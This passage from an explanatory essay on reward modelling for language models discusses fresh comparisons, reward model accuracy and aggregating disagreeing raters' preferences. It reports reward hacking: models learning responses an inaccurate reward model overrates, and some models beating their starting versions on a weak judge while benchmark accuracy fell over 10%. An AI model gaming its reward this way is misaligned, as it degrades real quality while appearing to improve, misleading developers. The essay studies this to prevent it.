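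A reward model can follow the advice to model only the region near the best and be imprecise about poor responses, but it must not overrate any response that training could reach. Underrating a good response only means missing an improvement. Optimism about uncertain responses therefore belongs in the choice of questions for raters, not in the training target. Showing a rater an uncertain response does little harm, but training a language model to produce it could go badly wrong. Melikidze and colleagues mention work that instead penalises uncertain rewards during training.

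### Fresh comparisons or a more accurate reward model

Collecting comparisons while the language model changes restores the feedback loop that protects the artist. When the language model starts to write a kind of response that the reward model overrates, people see it and reject it. Asghari and colleagues tested a version that retrains both models after every 25,600 choices. They note that shorter intervals are known to work better, and their online method updates after every 64 choices.

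Fresh comparisons aren't enough by themselves. In the same study, the win rates of earlier online methods rose and then collapsed, even though new choices kept arriving. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number $\epsilon$ to the training signal, which became

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon.$$

This changes how the language model learns from a comparison, not which comparisons it gets, so stale data can't have been the only cause of the collapse.

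New comparisons also can't correct a judge who is wrong. Oh and colleagues collected new judgements throughout training. With the weakest judge, some language models beat their starting versions in more than 90% of that judge's comparisons, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10%. Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Gemma-2B, a small Google model, was trained to be harmless using a judge specialised in safety, choosing pairs at random lowered accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy barely changed.

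A broadly accurate reward model is useful because it has to score many responses that no person sees. In the online method of Asghari and colleagues, each batch of 64 choices leads to training on about 256 pairs, and the reward model alone judges about three quarters of them. Those pairs contain the responses it scores highest and lowest, where overrated responses are most likely to appear. In their experiments, learning from choices without a reward model did much worse. Broad accuracy matters even more if developers want to reuse the reward model to train a different language model, which may make mistakes that the first one never made.

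On this evidence, new comparisons are the better protection as long as people keep answering. Once they stop, further training depends on how accurately the reward model scores responses nobody has compared.

How much exploration is acceptable also depends on who gives the feedback. Paid raters lose little by reading a bad response, so simple regret is the natural measure. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* treats feedback from online users as a separate setting. These users want a good response every time, so cumulative regret matters too.

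### Whose valuation function?

The artist has one set of tastes, but a reward model usually learns from many people. Dwaracherla and colleagues estimate that their simulated person would give the same answer to a repeated question only 62% of the time. They think this inconsistency mostly comes from disagreement between raters, since one person asked twice would rarely change their mind. If so, a typical question splits raters about 74 to 26.

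There may be no single valuation function that fits a whole group of people, although the usual model assumes there is one and treats this disagreement as noise around it. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but no single function can represent the group's preferences. The best-fitting reward model would give all three responses the same score and predict an even split on every pair.

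A function that fits people's choices may still not represent what is best for the group. Suppose 60% of people value response A above B by 0.5, and the other 40% value B above A by 3. If nobody makes mistakes, A wins 60% of comparisons, although B is worth 0.9 more on average. This happens because choices don't show how strongly each person cares, which is a version of the problem that Whitfill and Slocum identified.

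Zhou and Biyik designed their method for a single person. When they used labels from a crowd, neither their method nor any of the four methods they compared it with predicted the choices well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that a model that can represent several distinct sets of preferences might do better, though it could be slower to update.

Exploration as described here wouldn't reveal such groups, because it means choosing informative pairs of responses without considering who is answering. If 60% of answers favour one response, people may be divided into two groups with firm opinions, or everyone may be nearly indifferent. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because people with firm opinions would nearly always repeat their answers, while nearly indifferent people would do so only 52% of the time.
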